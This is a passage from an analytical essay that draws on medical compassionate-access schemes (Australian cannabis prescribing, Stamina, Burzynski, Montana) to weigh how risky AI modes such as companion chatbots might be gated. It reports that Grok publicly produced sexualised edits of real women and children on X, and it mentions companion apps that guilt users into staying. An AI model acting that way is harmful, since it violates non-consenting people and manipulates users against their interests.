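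(1/4)³ = 1 in 64

chance of passing at the first attempt, but is certain to pass eventually if the screen allows unlimited tries. Questions will be most useful if they target the beliefs that are likely to hurt people. A companion mode might ask what will happen to the character if the company withdraws the model. Someone who answers that it will stay the same forever needs an explanation before going any further.

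**A cooling-off period** gives people time to reconsider. In the survey by Joffe and colleagues, patients who did not sign at the first discussion knew more about their trial. Careful people may be more likely both to wait and to read, so this doesn't prove that waiting helps. Still, a day's delay does almost no harm to someone using an AI companion, whereas it may do considerable harm to a dying patient. The delay would catch impulsive decisions, including those made late at night in a bad week, but it would not address attachment that develops afterwards.

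Only **renewed consent** deals directly with that problem. A developer could ask again after a month, and whenever an update noticeably changes how the model behaves. But by then the user may already be attached, and has learned to click through prompts. Showing users facts about themselves that they could not have known at the start would probably help, such as that they planned to use the mode for three hours a week and are using it for twenty. Access could also lapse unless the user renews it, much as a patient's treatment ends after the agreed course unless the doctor applies for more.

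**Limits set in advance** let users decide before the attachment forms. On the first day, a user could choose a maximum of five hours a week and no use after midnight. British gambling rules offer a sensible model for changing such limits. A lower spending limit takes effect at once, but a higher one takes effect only after at least 24 hours. The user can still change the limit later, just not in the middle of a conversation, which answers the objection that an earlier self has no right to overrule a later one. This seems the most promising of the four, because it reduces the risk without anyone else judging how the user should live. Its main weakness is that the people who most need a limit may never set one, so the developer should probably start everyone with a moderate limit and let them change it.

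All of this helps only with self-regarding risk, since no user can consent on behalf of a stranger.

### Consent is not a waiver

Consenting to a risk means permitting something to happen, while signing a waiver means giving up the right to sue if it goes wrong. Companies often put both in the same document, but US research rules separate them. A consent form may not include wording that makes patients give up, or appear to give up, their legal rights, or that releases the doctor or the sponsor from liability for negligence. In a 2011 joint draft with the FDA, the federal health department (HHS) explains that the ban covers wording whose general effect is to free someone from responsibility for malpractice or negligence.

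A consent form may still state that patients or their insurers will have to pay for treating an injury, and the FDA's model form includes sample wording for this. Patients need to know about this cost, and the statement leaves them free to sue if somebody was careless. Borysowski and Górski would also require doctors to say explicitly when no compensation is available.

Under Right to Try, companies don't need a waiver, because their legal protection applies whatever the consent form contains. The Act describes the treatment as involving "an informed assumption of risk", but it sets no standard for how informed the patient must be.

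An adult who chooses a companion mode can reasonably accept the risk of becoming attached to it and being hurt by that attachment. This doesn't mean they have agreed to let the developer ignore a known fault, such as a model that encourages users to stop seeing their friends. A user can't detect that kind of fault from a single conversation, but the developer can by looking across thousands. If the consent screen also worked as a waiver, the developer would have less reason to fix faults that only it can find.

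## Can doctors, or anyone else, work as gatekeepers at scale?

A patient can't get a drug through expanded access, however well they understand the risks, unless a doctor also thinks it is worth trying and takes responsibility for it. An AI developer could copy this by asking somebody to vouch for each applicant. But the FDA receives only about 3,600 single-patient requests a year, and a popular gated mode could attract hundreds of times as many.

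A doctor provides safeguards that a consent form can't. A doctor who has treated someone for years knows facts that the patient might forget or hide. The doctor also has a duty to refuse requests likely to hurt the patient, and can lose their licence for ignoring that duty. After treatment begins, the doctor will see the patient again and can stop it.

In a comment under Attwooll's *‘We need national reform’* (2025), an article on a news site for general practitioners, an anonymous Australian GP described treating a man with schizophrenia and a history of drug dependence. The GP checked his prescription records and found that an online clinic was prescribing him cannabis containing THC, the ingredient that makes people high and can bring on psychosis. The clinic's doctor was licensed but did not know the patient. The man said the clinic had never asked about his history, though the GP doubted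 this.

Australia's experience with medicinal cannabis is a good test of whether doctors can still do this job when demand is very high.

### Two routes built for exceptions

Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), has approved only two cannabis medicines, one for certain kinds of epilepsy and one for symptoms of multiple sclerosis. More than 99% of the cannabis products that Australians get on prescription are unapproved. The TGA's *Medicinal Cannabis Consultation, Practitioner Obligations and Patient Understanding* (2026) describes the two routes through which doctors obtain them.

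The Special Access Scheme works patient by patient. If someone will probably die within months, the doctor can supply the drug immediately and notify the TGA within 28 days. For anyone else, the doctor must apply and wait for an approval letter, which is usually valid for two years. This resembles a single-patient request in the US, except that the TGA does not assess the case in depth. It also approves a category of ingredient instead of a brand, so it often doesn't know which product the patient receives.

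The Authorised Prescriber route lets a doctor treat a class of patients with the same condition, usually for two to five years. The doctor doesn't need permission for each patient and only has to report numbers every six months. At first, doctors needed the backing of an ethics committee or a specialist college to prescribe cannabis this way. In November 2021 the TGA added some cannabis products to a list of medicines with an established history of use, which doctors can prescribe without that backing.

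Under both routes the doctor must first consider approved treatments, then get the patient's consent and take responsibility for the outcome. When the government opened these routes to cannabis, it expected a fairly small number of doctors to prescribe a few products to patients with unusual needs, according to the TGA's *Reviewing the safety and regulatory oversight of unapproved medicinal cannabis products* (2025).

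### From 18,000 patients to about a million

About 18,000 Australians used unapproved cannabis products in 2019, and more than a million had done so by January 2024. These figures come from *Regulators come together as one million Australians turn to medicinal cannabis treatments* (2024), a statement by Ahpra, the agency that registers health practitioners and investigates complaints about them.

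The figure of one million patients is probably too high. The TGA says that nobody knows the true number, because its six-monthly reports count a person once for each approval their doctor uses. Someone who takes both an oil and dried flower may appear twice, and again after changing doctors. If Ahpra relied on these reports, as seems likely, it counted some people several times, though the growth was still enormous.

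The TGA authorised at least 979,000 applications in 2024, according to *Confusing for doctors, inequitable for patients* (Hallinan, 2025). That figure counts applications, not patients. The TGA itself reports 177,762 approvals under the Special Access Scheme that year, up from 57,711 in 2020. The other four-fifths or so presumably came through the Authorised Prescriber route, where no official considers the individual patient.

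The reasons for prescribing also changed. The government intended prescriptions for people who were dying, had severe epilepsy, or had pain that nothing else relieved, but most are now for chronic pain, anxiety and sleep problems. The FDA asks for more evidence as a program grows, but Australia loosened its checks in 2021, while the numbers were rising.

### Under four minutes a script

In July 2025 Ahpra and the professional boards announced that eight practitioners had each issued more than 10,000 cannabis prescriptions in six months. One appeared to have issued more than 17,000. Six months contains about 130 working days, so if that practitioner worked eight hours a day without a break, the time available was

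130 × 8 × 60 = 62,400 minutes, and
62,400 ÷ 17,000 ≈ 3.7 minutes per script.

One patient can receive several scripts, though. Brad McKay, a Sydney GP quoted in The Medical Republic's *Cannabis prescription numbers don’t tell the whole story*, said he might write one person three scripts because two of the products could be out of stock, and in most states a pharmacist can't substitute another. At three scripts per patient, the busiest practitioner would have had 11 minutes per patient, which is tight but not absurd. Ahpra accepts that a high script count indicates only possible risk.

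But this one was extraordinarily high. Nicholas Bassal, a doctor who strongly favours medicinal cannabis, commented under Attwooll's article that he had written 3,000 scripts in five years. The busiest practitioner worked at about 57 times that rate.

Ahpra also had more direct evidence of poor practice, which the Nursing and Midwifery Board of Australia set out in *Guidance on medicinal cannabis prescribing targets unsafe practice* (2025). Some consultations lasted only seconds. Some practitioners had not checked patients' identities and had prescribed to people under 18. Others had not asked about mental health before a patient became psychotic and needed hospital care. Ahpra's chief executive, Justin Untersteiner, said that some businesses used online questionnaires that "coach patients to say 'the right thing'".

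Coaching is harder to detect than a very short appointment because it produces good paperwork. The file shows a patient with a suitable condition who has tried other treatments and has no history of psychosis, so an auditor who read only the file would find nothing wrong.

Since September 2023, the Medical Board's guidelines had stated that prescribing from a questionnaire without a live consultation was not good practice, according to Hospital + Healthcare's *Updated telehealth guidelines focus on real-time consults* (2023).

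### Who pays the gatekeeper

Some cannabis companies own the clinic, employ its doctors and sell the product those doctors prescribe. Claire Noonan, a GP who worked briefly for a cannabis company, told newsGP that her contract made her pay depend on writing prescriptions. She had the clause removed but still felt pressure to prescribe what patients asked for instead of what she thought best. A doctor paid this way still has a duty to the patient and could lose their licence, but earns nothing for refusing a prescription.

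Complaints revealed little of this. Between July 2019 and early 2024, Ahpra and its partner regulator in Queensland received only 267 complaints about cannabis prescribing or dispensing, or about 0.5% of all complaints Ahpra received. Most of the patients' concerns were about cost, access, or getting a lower dose than they wanted, so some were objecting to a doctor's caution. Patients who get what they want after a two-minute call have little reason to complain. Ahpra has since said it will investigate practitioners who prescribe at high rates even if nobody has complained.

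### The case for easier access

Bassal called cannabis oil the most effective treatment he had seen in 47 years of practice for several chronic conditions. Another doctor, who opposes THC products, wrote that cannabidiol, a cannabis compound that doesn't make people high, had helped some patients stop taking opioids or sedatives. These are testimonials, and some of the patients might have improved anyway. The trial evidence is mixed, but Hallinan cites a TGA review in which some trials suggested moderate pain relief for a subset of patients.

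People who might benefit from medicinal cannabis often can't get a prescription from their usual doctor. In a poll of 1,892 GPs reported in Hoffman's *Medicinal cannabis*, only 5% said they prescribed it. Vicki Kotsirilos, one of the first GPs to become an authorised prescriber, said opioids are easier to prescribe because applying to the TGA is so arduous. The online clinics have checklists that speed up the application. The paperwork may therefore have discouraged the doctors who knew their patients best and led those patients to use businesses designed to complete it quickly.

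Strict limits could also push people back to illegal suppliers, as the Penington Institute (2025), a drug policy organisation, warned the TGA. More than half of Australians who used cannabis for medical reasons in 2025 always had a prescription, according to Jones's *More medical users of cannabis seeking legal pathways, new data finds* (2026). The others got at least some of their cannabis without one, so an alternative supply exists.

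Most GPs in the poll wanted changes, and 82% thought people were misusing the two routes. They split almost evenly on abolishing the routes for cannabis, with 52% at least slightly in favour and 47% opposed. The psychiatrists' college wants to abolish them. The Australian Medical Association would instead ban prescribing through online clinics that sell directly to patients.

It is hard to say how much harm the easy prescribing did. Ahpra cites reports of people arriving at emergency departments with psychosis, but gives no total. By March 2026 the TGA had not identified a safety signal for any unapproved cannabis product in its routine analysis, although it thinks many adverse events go unreported.

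### What the regulators did in 2026

The regulators left both routes open, although the TGA had said in August 2025 that the routes were "no longer appropriate" for so many patients. It then received 790 submissions. The TGA's *Findings from the consultation on the safety and regulatory oversight* (2026), a discussion paper from March, lists the immediate steps as telling patients that the products are unapproved, reminding prescribers of their duties and preparing a safety report. Changes to the access routes would come later. Jones (2026) reports in *Regulatory reform must speed up, insists MCCA chair Fiona Patten* that in September the head of the industry's council said she was shocked to hear that reform might still be 18 months away. The review excluded the online clinics because other parts of the health department are responsible for them.

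Enforcement moved faster. In September Ahpra issued new guidance on prescribing unapproved medicines, aimed partly at high-volume online clinics. It also warned the owners of such businesses that influencing a doctor's decisions is a criminal offence (Jones, *AHPRA warns business owners over closed loop models*, 2026). The Federal Court ordered an online clinic and its former director to pay A$6.95 million over cannabis advertising, including A$6.5 million from the clinic (AJP, *Telehealth service cops $6.5m cannabis ad fine*, 2026). In late November the TGA was seeking nearly A$8 million from another firm, Cannatrek, and its former chief executive (O'Donoghue, *Cannatrek admits advertising breach*, 2026).

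Regulators have disciplined individual prescribers too. Justin Welsh ran an online practice alone and wrote 2,000 cannabis scripts a month. The Medical Board barred him from prescribing for more than a year, and he returned to work in November 2026 under strict supervision, as Sheldon (2026) reports in *Justin Welsh cleared to return to medicinal cannabis prescribing under strict supervision*.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement works. Medicinal cannabis sales fell 28%, from 3.70 million units in the first half of 2025 to 2.65 million in the second, according to The Medical Republic's *Medicinal cannabis crackdowns are actually working*. Rhys Cohen of the Penington Institute says the rules did not change substantially during that time. Regulators had restated the existing rules and had probably stepped up monitoring. This makes enforcement a likely cause of the fall, but sales figures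 can't show how many of the lost prescriptions were bad ones. However, the TGA approved 19,188 Special Access applications in September 2026, up from a monthly average of about 14,800 in 2024, according to Jones's *Number of SAS-B prescribers in September falls to lowest of the year* (2026).

Regulators have found it harder to make doctors know their patients. In October 2025 Ahpra published advice that online practitioners should prescribe only to people they had already seen face to face. Two days later, according to newsGP, Ahpra amended its website and said the Medical Board's guidelines had not changed. Requiring a prior face-to-face visit would have stopped most of the careless prescribing by online clinics, but it would also have cut off people who live far from any doctor willing to prescribe.

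### Stimulants by subscription

The same thing happened in the United States with Done Global, which sold online treatment for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) by subscription. According to the US Justice Department, Done kept first appointments under 30 minutes and told its clinicians to prescribe stimulants such as Adderall even to people who didn't qualify. It paid them based on how many patients had prescriptions, and nothing for follow-up visits. Prosecutors said the company arranged prescriptions for more than 40 million pills and took in over $100 million. In November 2025 a federal jury convicted its founder, Ruthia He, and its clinical president, David Brody, of conspiring to distribute the drugs illegally.

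After they were arrested in June 2024, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that 30,000 to 50,000 patients might lose access to treatment. Many of them presumably had ADHD. When a gatekeeper approves nearly everyone, closing it hurts the people who should have qualified along with those who shouldn't have.

### What makes a gatekeeper reliable

Nobody has run an experiment on this, but these cases suggest that gatekeepers can work at scale if they are independent of the seller, have manageable caseloads, are audited regularly, and face personal penalties for careless decisions.

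The gatekeeper's independence from the seller probably matters most, because a seller that controls the gatekeeper can also set the caseload and the pay. But the fall in Australian sales suggests that audits and penalties can help considerably even where sellers still own clinics. Penalties do little without audits. Every Australian prescriber could lose their licence throughout the boom, but this didn't stop the worst of them until Ahpra started counting prescriptions.

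Penalties also have to apply to the people who design the business. The Pharmacy Board of Australia (2025) reminded practitioners that they, not their employers, are responsible for the care they give online. If regulators punish only the practitioner, the owner can hire another one. The Done convictions and the Australian court's order against a former director applied to people higher up in the companies.

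The table applies the four conditions to people and organisations that could act as gatekeepers for an AI mode. Its entries are inferences from the medical cases and how existing AI programs work.

| Possible gatekeeper | Independent of the developer? | Caseload | Audit | Penalty for careless approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's own doctor or therapist | Yes | Small | Difficult, as the records are private | Could lose a licence |
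| Online clinic that sells approvals | Only if the developer doesn't pay it | As large as the clinic likes | Possible, by counting approvals | Could lose a licence, if a regulator looks |
| Employer | Yes, but it wants the access | Its own staff | Developer can compare use with the stated work | Loses its own access |
| Professional body | Mostly, though members pay its fees | Its own members | Outsiders could recheck a sample | Developer stops accepting its word |
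| Identity-check firm | No, the developer pays it | Almost unlimited | Easy to test with false documents | Loses the contract |
| Developer's own staff | No | Depends on the budget | Only if the developer lets outsiders in | Usually none for the reviewer |

Doctors would be a poor choice for deciding who can use a companion mode. Most healthy adults have no therapist, and a GP who sees them once a year has little basis for predicting whether they will become dependent on a chatbot. If developers required a medical letter, online clinics would soon sell them. Doctors could be more useful when a developer has paused someone's access because of an apparent crisis, since they would have a specific medical question to answer and few enough people to examine properly.

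For security work, a professional body could vouch for independent researchers, as employers already do for their staff. It would need to investigate complaints and expel members who attacked systems without permission, and developers would have to report any member they caught doing this.

An identity-check firm fails the test of independence, but this matters less because whether an applicant is 18 has a definite answer. Anyone can measure the firm's errors by sending it people whose age they know. Independence matters far more when the gatekeeper has to use judgment, for example about whether a research project is legitimate, because it is then hard to prove that a convenient answer was wrong.

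### A million applications

Suppose a developer decides to have its own staff review everyone, and a million adults apply in a year. If each application takes 15 minutes and a full-time reviewer works 1,800 hours a year, then

1,000,000 × 0.25 = 250,000 hours, and
250,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 139 reviewers.

If each reviewer cost $150,000 a year, the total would be about $21 million, or $21 per applicant, which a large AI company could easily afford. Timing would be a bigger problem, because if all the applications arrived in the month after launch, the developer would need nearly 1,700 reviewers to keep up and would be tempted to cut each review from 15 minutes to five. Rechecking every user each quarter would quadruple the yearly work.

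But a reviewer won't learn much from 15 minutes with a stranger's answers. Like the doctor at the online clinic, they would have a completed form and no knowledge of the person. Applicants would also share the right answers online, so the developer wouldn't even have to coach them.

It would make more sense to spend the time unevenly. Software could check everyone's age, and people could review only the applications that raised a specific concern. If that were 5% of the million, reviewers could spend two hours on each, eight times as long as before, and the work would take

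50,000 × 2 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 56 reviewers.

Two hours is enough to call an employer or ask for records. But this only works if the software flags the right 5%, so the audit should include some applications that it did not flag.

Audits take little time by comparison. Outside auditors could recheck 400 randomly chosen approvals in 400 hours, at an hour each. If 5% of all approvals were mistakes that the auditors could recognise, they would find about 20 in the sample and could estimate the overall rate of such mistakes to within roughly two percentage points. They should speak to some of the applicants as well as read their files, because a coached applicant's file will look fine.

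## How have sellers exploited compassionate access?

Australia's online cannabis clinics sold products that some doctors had good reasons to prescribe. Other sellers have used compassionate access to supply treatments that lacked good evidence. An Italian foundation did this for a few years and a Texas clinic for decades.

### The Stamina Foundation

The Stamina Foundation, founded in 2009 and led by Davide Vannoni, claimed it could turn stem cells from bone marrow into nerve cells. It offered injections of these cells to people with Parkinson's disease, muscular dystrophy and similar conditions. Its promoters gave no details of the method. A journal eventually described results in three patients, but the account of the procedure was still inadequate, according to *Stem cell therapy* (Solarino, Laforgia and colleagues, 2015).

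A 2006 Italian decree allowed doctors to use experimental cell therapies outside trials, but only if some published data justified it. Stamina had no such data, but the ethics committee of the Spedali Civili, a public hospital in Brescia, authorised the treatment. In 2012 the Italian medicines agency inspected the hospital, refused compassionate use, and banned it from collecting, growing or injecting the cells.

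That September the regional administrative court confirmed that the evidence was lacking and that the ethics committee had not given a valid opinion on each patient. Families then turned to labour judges, who in Italy hear urgent claims for medical care the state must provide. Many judges ordered the hospital to give the injections. Each judge saw one family with a severely ill relative and had no results from other patients to weigh against the family's hopes.

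In 2013, under intense public pressure, parliament passed Law 57, which let patients who had already started treatment continue it within the National Health Service. The law cited their deep anguish and the absence of serious side effects. The second reason was weak because nobody had run a trial that could show whether the injections were safe. Politicians also provided money for a trial, but two scientific committees appointed by the health minister concluded that the method was too poor to test and that a trial would not be safe for patients. In November 2014 the health ministry accepted that the trial could not go ahead.

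The higher courts sided with the scientists. Italy's Constitutional Court held that decisions about treatments must rest on scientific evidence, and that new patients were not entitled to the treatment just because existing patients could continue it. The European Court of Human Rights found that refusing access did not violate anyone's rights. Prosecutors in Turin had been investigating fraud and unlawful medical practice, and the founder's case ended in a plea bargain in 2015. *Compassionate use of experimental therapies* (Zettler, 2015) reports that by then more than 100 people had received the treatment and many had paid thousands of euros.

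The treating doctors were a weaker safeguard than they are meant to be in expanded access. The prosecutors found that the people giving the injections did not seem to know what was in them. Some doctors at Brescia later refused to carry out the court orders, and Solarino and colleagues argue that the law should not punish them for refusing.

Another group of Italian doctors also gave stem cells as compassionate treatment, to children with a severe muscle-wasting disease. When the cells didn't work, the hospital and its ethics committee stopped taking new patients. So compassionate use of an unproven cell therapy can end quickly if the people running it are willing to report that it failed.

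Zettler, a former FDA lawyer, concludes that expert agencies should make these decisions, since judges and politicians find it very hard to refuse sympathetic patients. The Italian case fits this conclusion well, because the agency made the right decision and others overruled it. But in Texas the expert agency itself agreed to the arrangement.

### The Burzynski clinic

Stanislaw Burzynski, a doctor in Houston, invented antineoplastons, a group of substances he first isolated from human blood and urine and gave to cancer patients. He also manufactured them, owned the clinic and led the trials, according to *The Antineoplaston Anomaly* (1998), an investigation by the cancer-research newsletter The Cancer Letter.

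In 1991 government scientists reviewed Burzynski's best cases and judged that seven of them justified a trial. Three leading medical centres ran it, but enrolled only nine patients. One investigator said three of the nine had to stop treatment because of severe side effects. The trial ended early in 1995 after a dispute with Burzynski, without showing whether the drug worked.

Later that year a grand jury charged Burzynski with 75 counts, including mail fraud. A judge let him stay free before his trial on condition that he gave antineoplastons only in FDA-approved clinical trials. His patients protested, and a Texas congressman featured them in hearings. Prosecutors pleaded with the FDA not to make a deal, because a deal would make Burzynski appear to be obeying the law. The FDA made one anyway, and let him open nearly identical phase 2 trials for every cancer he treated.

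Patients already taking the drug went into a separate study called CAN-1. In a memoir, Burzynski's lawyer later called CAN-1 "an artifice, a vehicle we and the FDA created" to supply the treatment legally. *The Burzynski Empire Strikes Back*, a critical blog post from Science-Based Medicine, quotes the memoir. The prosecution failed in 1997, when one trial ended in a hung jury and the other in an acquittal.

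By 1998 Burzynski was running 71 phase 2 trials at once, whereas researchers usually start with one to five diseases. He treated 963 patients in 1997, 538 of them in trials. The other 425, or 44%, were "special exceptions", a form of single-patient access. Three cancer specialists reviewed his annual report at the request of The Cancer Letter, and all concluded that the data could not be interpreted. He had grouped together patients at different stages and with different earlier treatments, and had counted a tumour staying about the same size as a good result.

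The FDA said it could stop a trial that was unsafe or unacceptably designed, but that the investigator was responsible for designing a good one. It ended single-patient access for breast cancer and one type of lung cancer after the trials showed no response. Overall, though, it said Burzynski had treated several thousand people over two decades without gathering enough information to tell whether the drug was safe or effective.

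### What the trials produced

Antineoplastons are still not approved anywhere. Burzynski Research Institute's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for the year to February 2025, lists 37 papers by the clinic since 2014. Only nine are titled as final reports on a phase 2 trial, though 71 trials were under way in 1998. More than half describe a single patient, usually a long-term survivor. Some of the 2,297 people who took the drug would have survived unusually long without it, so these case reports are weak evidence that it works.

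The company also gives results for 12 of its trials. Added together, they enrolled 400 patients, of whom it counts 300 as evaluable. Tumours shrank by at least half or disappeared in 65 of them:

65 ÷ 300 ≈ 22%, or 65 ÷ 400 ≈ 16% of everyone enrolled.

That would be interesting in brain cancers that rarely respond to treatment, if the measurements were sound. In early 2013, FDA inspectors checked 27 patients from four of these trials and found that 18 did not meet the trial's own criteria for the outcome Burzynski had assigned them (FDA, 2013). These included 12 of the 19 patients whose tumours had supposedly shrunk or disappeared. The clinic had destroyed its original tumour measurements, so nobody could check them.

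### After a child's death

The inspection followed the death of a child in June 2012. The drug contains a lot of sodium, and the child had developed a dangerously high blood sodium level. The FDA stopped children from joining the trials that July, and adults in January 2013.

The inspectors found that 48 patients had received 102 overdoses since 2005. Families ran the infusion pumps at home, and in one case a father mistakenly gave the patient 24 hours' worth of the drug in two and a half hours. The clinic's staff heard about overdoses at regular meetings, but no record showed that they had done anything to prevent more. In December 2013 the FDA sent warning letters stating that Burzynski had inflated his success rates and failed to report side effects, according to USA Today, as quoted in Respectful Insolence's *The drip drip drip drip of FDA findings against Stanislaw Burzynski continues*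 (2013).

The ethics board, which had the same street address as the clinic, had done little to protect these patients. *Institutional Review Board*, the FDA letter restricting its work, states that most of the single-patient approvals in question came from the board's vice-chairman, a businessman in water rehabilitation with no clinical expertise. In at least two cases he had only the consent form to review. The rules then required the full board to meet on every such request, but children aged three, four and five got provisional approval to start treatment months before it met. Now that one member can approve a request alone, it matters more that this member is independent and has read the file.

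The company's figures on deaths are also hard to reconcile with the FDA's. In 1998 the agency said high sodium may have contributed to the deaths of 1.7% of the patients in the 1997 studies, or about nine of the 538. The company's latest report lists only six fatal cases among all 2,297 patients ever treated, and notes that no autopsy confirmed them. The FDA used a looser standard, counting deaths in which sodium may have played a part, but the gap is still large.

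Burzynski had answers to many of these criticisms. In 1998 he said that some patients had taken the drug for ten years without significant harm, that high sodium was usually minor and reversible, and that the investigators in the government trial had wanted to prove the drug didn't work. A Georgetown University specialist, a paid consultant of his, had reviewed about 40 scans and mostly agreed with his readings. These points justify a proper independent trial, and his company now expects the FDA to ask for one. In 2009 the company and the FDA agreed on a design for a phase 3 trial, but by 2025 the company had not enrolled anyone in one.

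The FDA lifted the hold in 2014 but imposed another in 2016 because of problems at the factory. A federal court then allowed one patient, a student with a fatal brain tumour, to resume treatment. He died in February 2017, and the FDA imposed a full hold that August.

### How a temporary exception lasts

Both sellers used an exception meant for rare cases to treat large numbers of people. Patients with terrible diseases then became their best advocates, as they had for laetrile. The sellers took in money while the evidence that might have ended the treatment was repeatedly postponed.

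These treatments were much harder to stop once patients were receiving them, because ending a patient's treatment looks like taking away their last hope, while refusing a new patient leaves them where they were. Italy's 2013 law protected patients who had already started, CAN-1 was created for such patients, and the American court intervened in 2016 for a man already being treated. An agency that doubts a treatment should therefore act while few people are using it, even though the agency will have the least evidence at that point.

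Exceptions for individual patients can also support an industry. The number of private stem-cell clinics in Australia grew from two to more than 40 after 2011 under a rule exempting doctors who treated patients with the patients' own cells, according to the review *The limited application of stem cells in medicine*.

### Why the US limits the price

American rules are meant to keep companies from profiting from expanded access. Under section 312.8 of the FDA's regulations, a company must get the agency's permission before charging for an investigational drug. It may recover only the direct costs of making or buying the drug and delivering it, such as materials, labour and shipping, but not research, buildings or general overheads. Companies running larger programs may also recover the cost of monitoring and reporting. For widespread treatment use, the company must also show that its trials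 are enrolling enough patients and that charging won't interfere with getting the drug approved.

Suppose a seller treats 500 patients a year and makes $10,000 from each beyond the cost of supply. That comes to

500 × $10,000 = $5 million a year

for as long as the question of whether the drug works stays open. A completed trial might bring approval and a much larger market, but most drugs fail, and a clear failure would end the $5 million. A seller who privately doubts the drug has every reason to keep the research going slowly. If the price only covers costs, the seller loses nothing by finishing and can make money only if the drug works.

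The rule limits the drug's price but not doctors' fees, so it does little to restrain someone who owns both the drug and the clinic. Burzynski's supporters said that his patients paid for "clinical management," not for antineoplastons, according to Science-Based Medicine's *Stanislaw Burzynski's cancer success stories*. Critics cited in RAPS's *FDA Warns Questionable Cancer Clinic Again for CGM*, a regulatory news report, say that patients paid heavily out of pocket. His company, the Burzynski Research Institute, has never had significant operating revenue and reports that his medical practice has been its only source of funding.

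There is a reasonable case for letting sellers charge something. A small company or hospital laboratory may be unable to give away an expensive drug, so if charging were banned, nobody would get it. Letting sellers recover only their costs solves that problem without making delay profitable.

### Montana's treatment centres

Montana has made experimental treatment a licensed business. In 2023, Senate Bill 422 extended the state's Right to Try law to patients who are not terminally ill, provided the drug has completed phase 1 trials. In 2025, Senate Bill 535 created a licence for centres that offer such treatments. The centres must obtain informed consent and set aside 2% of their net profits to help Montana residents get access.

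Supporters argue that someone with a painful chronic disease may have as good a reason to take a risk as someone who is dying. People with money already travel to clinics abroad, and a licensed centre in the US could at least be inspected. Some want to slow ageing, which affects everyone but doesn't fit rules written for patients with months to live. They also hope the centres will bring research and investment to the state.

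These are serious arguments, and Montana's law would exclude a secret treatment like the one in Brescia, which had never been through phase 1. But phase 1 mostly tests safety in a few dozen people. The 2% rule also depends on the centres making profits, which they can do whether or not anybody finds out if the treatments work. A better condition would have required each centre to report every patient's outcome to an independent registry, and to stop offering a treatment whose trials had stalled.

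Federal law limits what Montana can do. A company still generally needs the FDA's permission to ship an unapproved drug across state lines, and the federal Right to Try law covers only life-threatening conditions. The centres may therefore have trouble finding drugs to offer.

### Grok's paying users

At the start of 2026, people on the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by X's owner xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the woman's own photograph.

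On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. This probably reduced the number of images, since most users don't pay. X also had payment details for those who continued, which could help the police identify them. But non-subscribers could still make images in the separate Grok app, and subscribers could do everything that anyone could do before. The women in the photographs had not consented, and a user's subscription didn't change that. The British prime minister's office complained that X had turned the making of unlawful images into a premium service.

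Regulators did not treat the payment barrier as a solution. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X, and California's attorney general announced one two days later. X then said it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. The European Commission opened its own proceedings on 26 January. Blocking these edits was better than requiring payment because it restricted the harmful act, whereas the payment barrier had only restricted who could do it, regardless of their purpose.

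The payment barrier also gave X a financial interest in the feature. If some people subscribed to make these images, X earned money from them and would have lost them as subscribers under a stricter rule. The medical charging rule exists to prevent that kind of conflict.

### Subscriptions and engagement

A companion mode creates a similar conflict even though its risks fall mainly on the user. If users pay monthly, the developer earns more from those who can't bring themselves to leave. A free mode can have the same problem if investors judge the company by how much time people spend on it. This may help explain why some companion apps try to make users feel guilty for saying goodbye. The developer also has a reason not to study whether heavy users become dependent, because finding that they do would threaten the income from its best customers.

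A seller's willingness to wait for research depends partly on how much money is at stake. OpenAI shelved its erotic mode to wait for long-term research when some investors expected little revenue from it, and waiting cost the company almost nothing. A start-up that sells only AI companions would be closer to Burzynski's position, because its whole income might depend on the question staying open. Existing users make it harder to withdraw a product here too, as OpenAI found when paying customers demanded GPT-4o back.

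A limit on price would do less for AI than it does for drugs. A drug company that can't profit from expanded access still has a reason to finish its trials, since approval lets it sell the drug to everyone. AI developers usually need no such approval, so removing the profit from a gated mode would take away a reason to avoid research without giving them a reason to do it. Developers would still be somewhat less tempted to keep users who ought to leave if they charged the same for the gated mode as for the default and didn't tie staff pay to how long people use it.

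## Do these programs learn from what happens to their users?

Burzynski treated several thousand people without finding out whether his drug worked, and a clear answer could have cost him his income. People without that motive often learn little from their programs too. Expanded access exists to treat patients, so doctors and companies rarely design it as an experiment, and many never publish the results.

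### What doctors report

A doctor who files a single-patient request has 15 days to tell the FDA about a serious, unexpected reaction, or seven days if it was fatal or life-threatening. The doctor should also send every report to the drug company, according to *Reporting Requirements for Single-Patient EA*, a guide from the Reagan-Udall Foundation, a non-profit that Congress created to support the FDA.

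Doctors often report little about what happened to their patients. In a presentation on single-patient requests for cancer drugs, FDA staff said they had received about 15% of annual reports. Some patients probably died or stopped treatment before a report was due, so this may not mean that 85% of doctors broke the rules. The staff also read 100 of the letters that doctors send when treatment ends. Most contained some information about the disease, but most were not useful. A doctor might write that the patient stopped because the cancer had progressed, without saying when, whether the tumour had shrunk first, or what side effects there were.

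Better letters would help, but they wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that everyone in the program takes the drug. Suppose 100 patients take it and 70 are alive six months later. Nobody can tell from the program's records whether 50 would have survived without the drug, which would mean it saved 20 people, or 80 would have, which would mean it killed ten.

Comparing expanded access patients with people treated elsewhere rarely shows whether the drug caused their outcomes, because the two groups usually differ in other ways, as they did in the ddI program. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug by chance.

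### How much gets published

Miller, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs*, looked up every program on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public register of studies. Of the 398 they found, eight (2%) had posted results there. Federal rules don't require anyone to submit results for expanded access, according to the National Library of Medicine, which runs the register.

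A newer count found public results for 69 of 152 completed studies (45%), a median of about four years after they finished, according to the NHS's *Public availability of results of ClinicalTrials.gov‐registered expanded access studies*, a short summary of the research. That rate is much higher than the one Miller and colleagues found, but the two figures can't show whether publication has improved, because the newer count included journal articles and covered only completed studies, whereas Miller and colleagues checked a single website and included programs of every status.

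Even published results can be hard to find. Borysowski and Górski (2021), in *ClinicalTrials.gov as a Source of Information About Expanded Access Programs*, checked 77 American expanded access studies published in journals and found only 33 on the register, so a doctor who relied on it would have missed more than half.

### 105,717 patients and no comparison group

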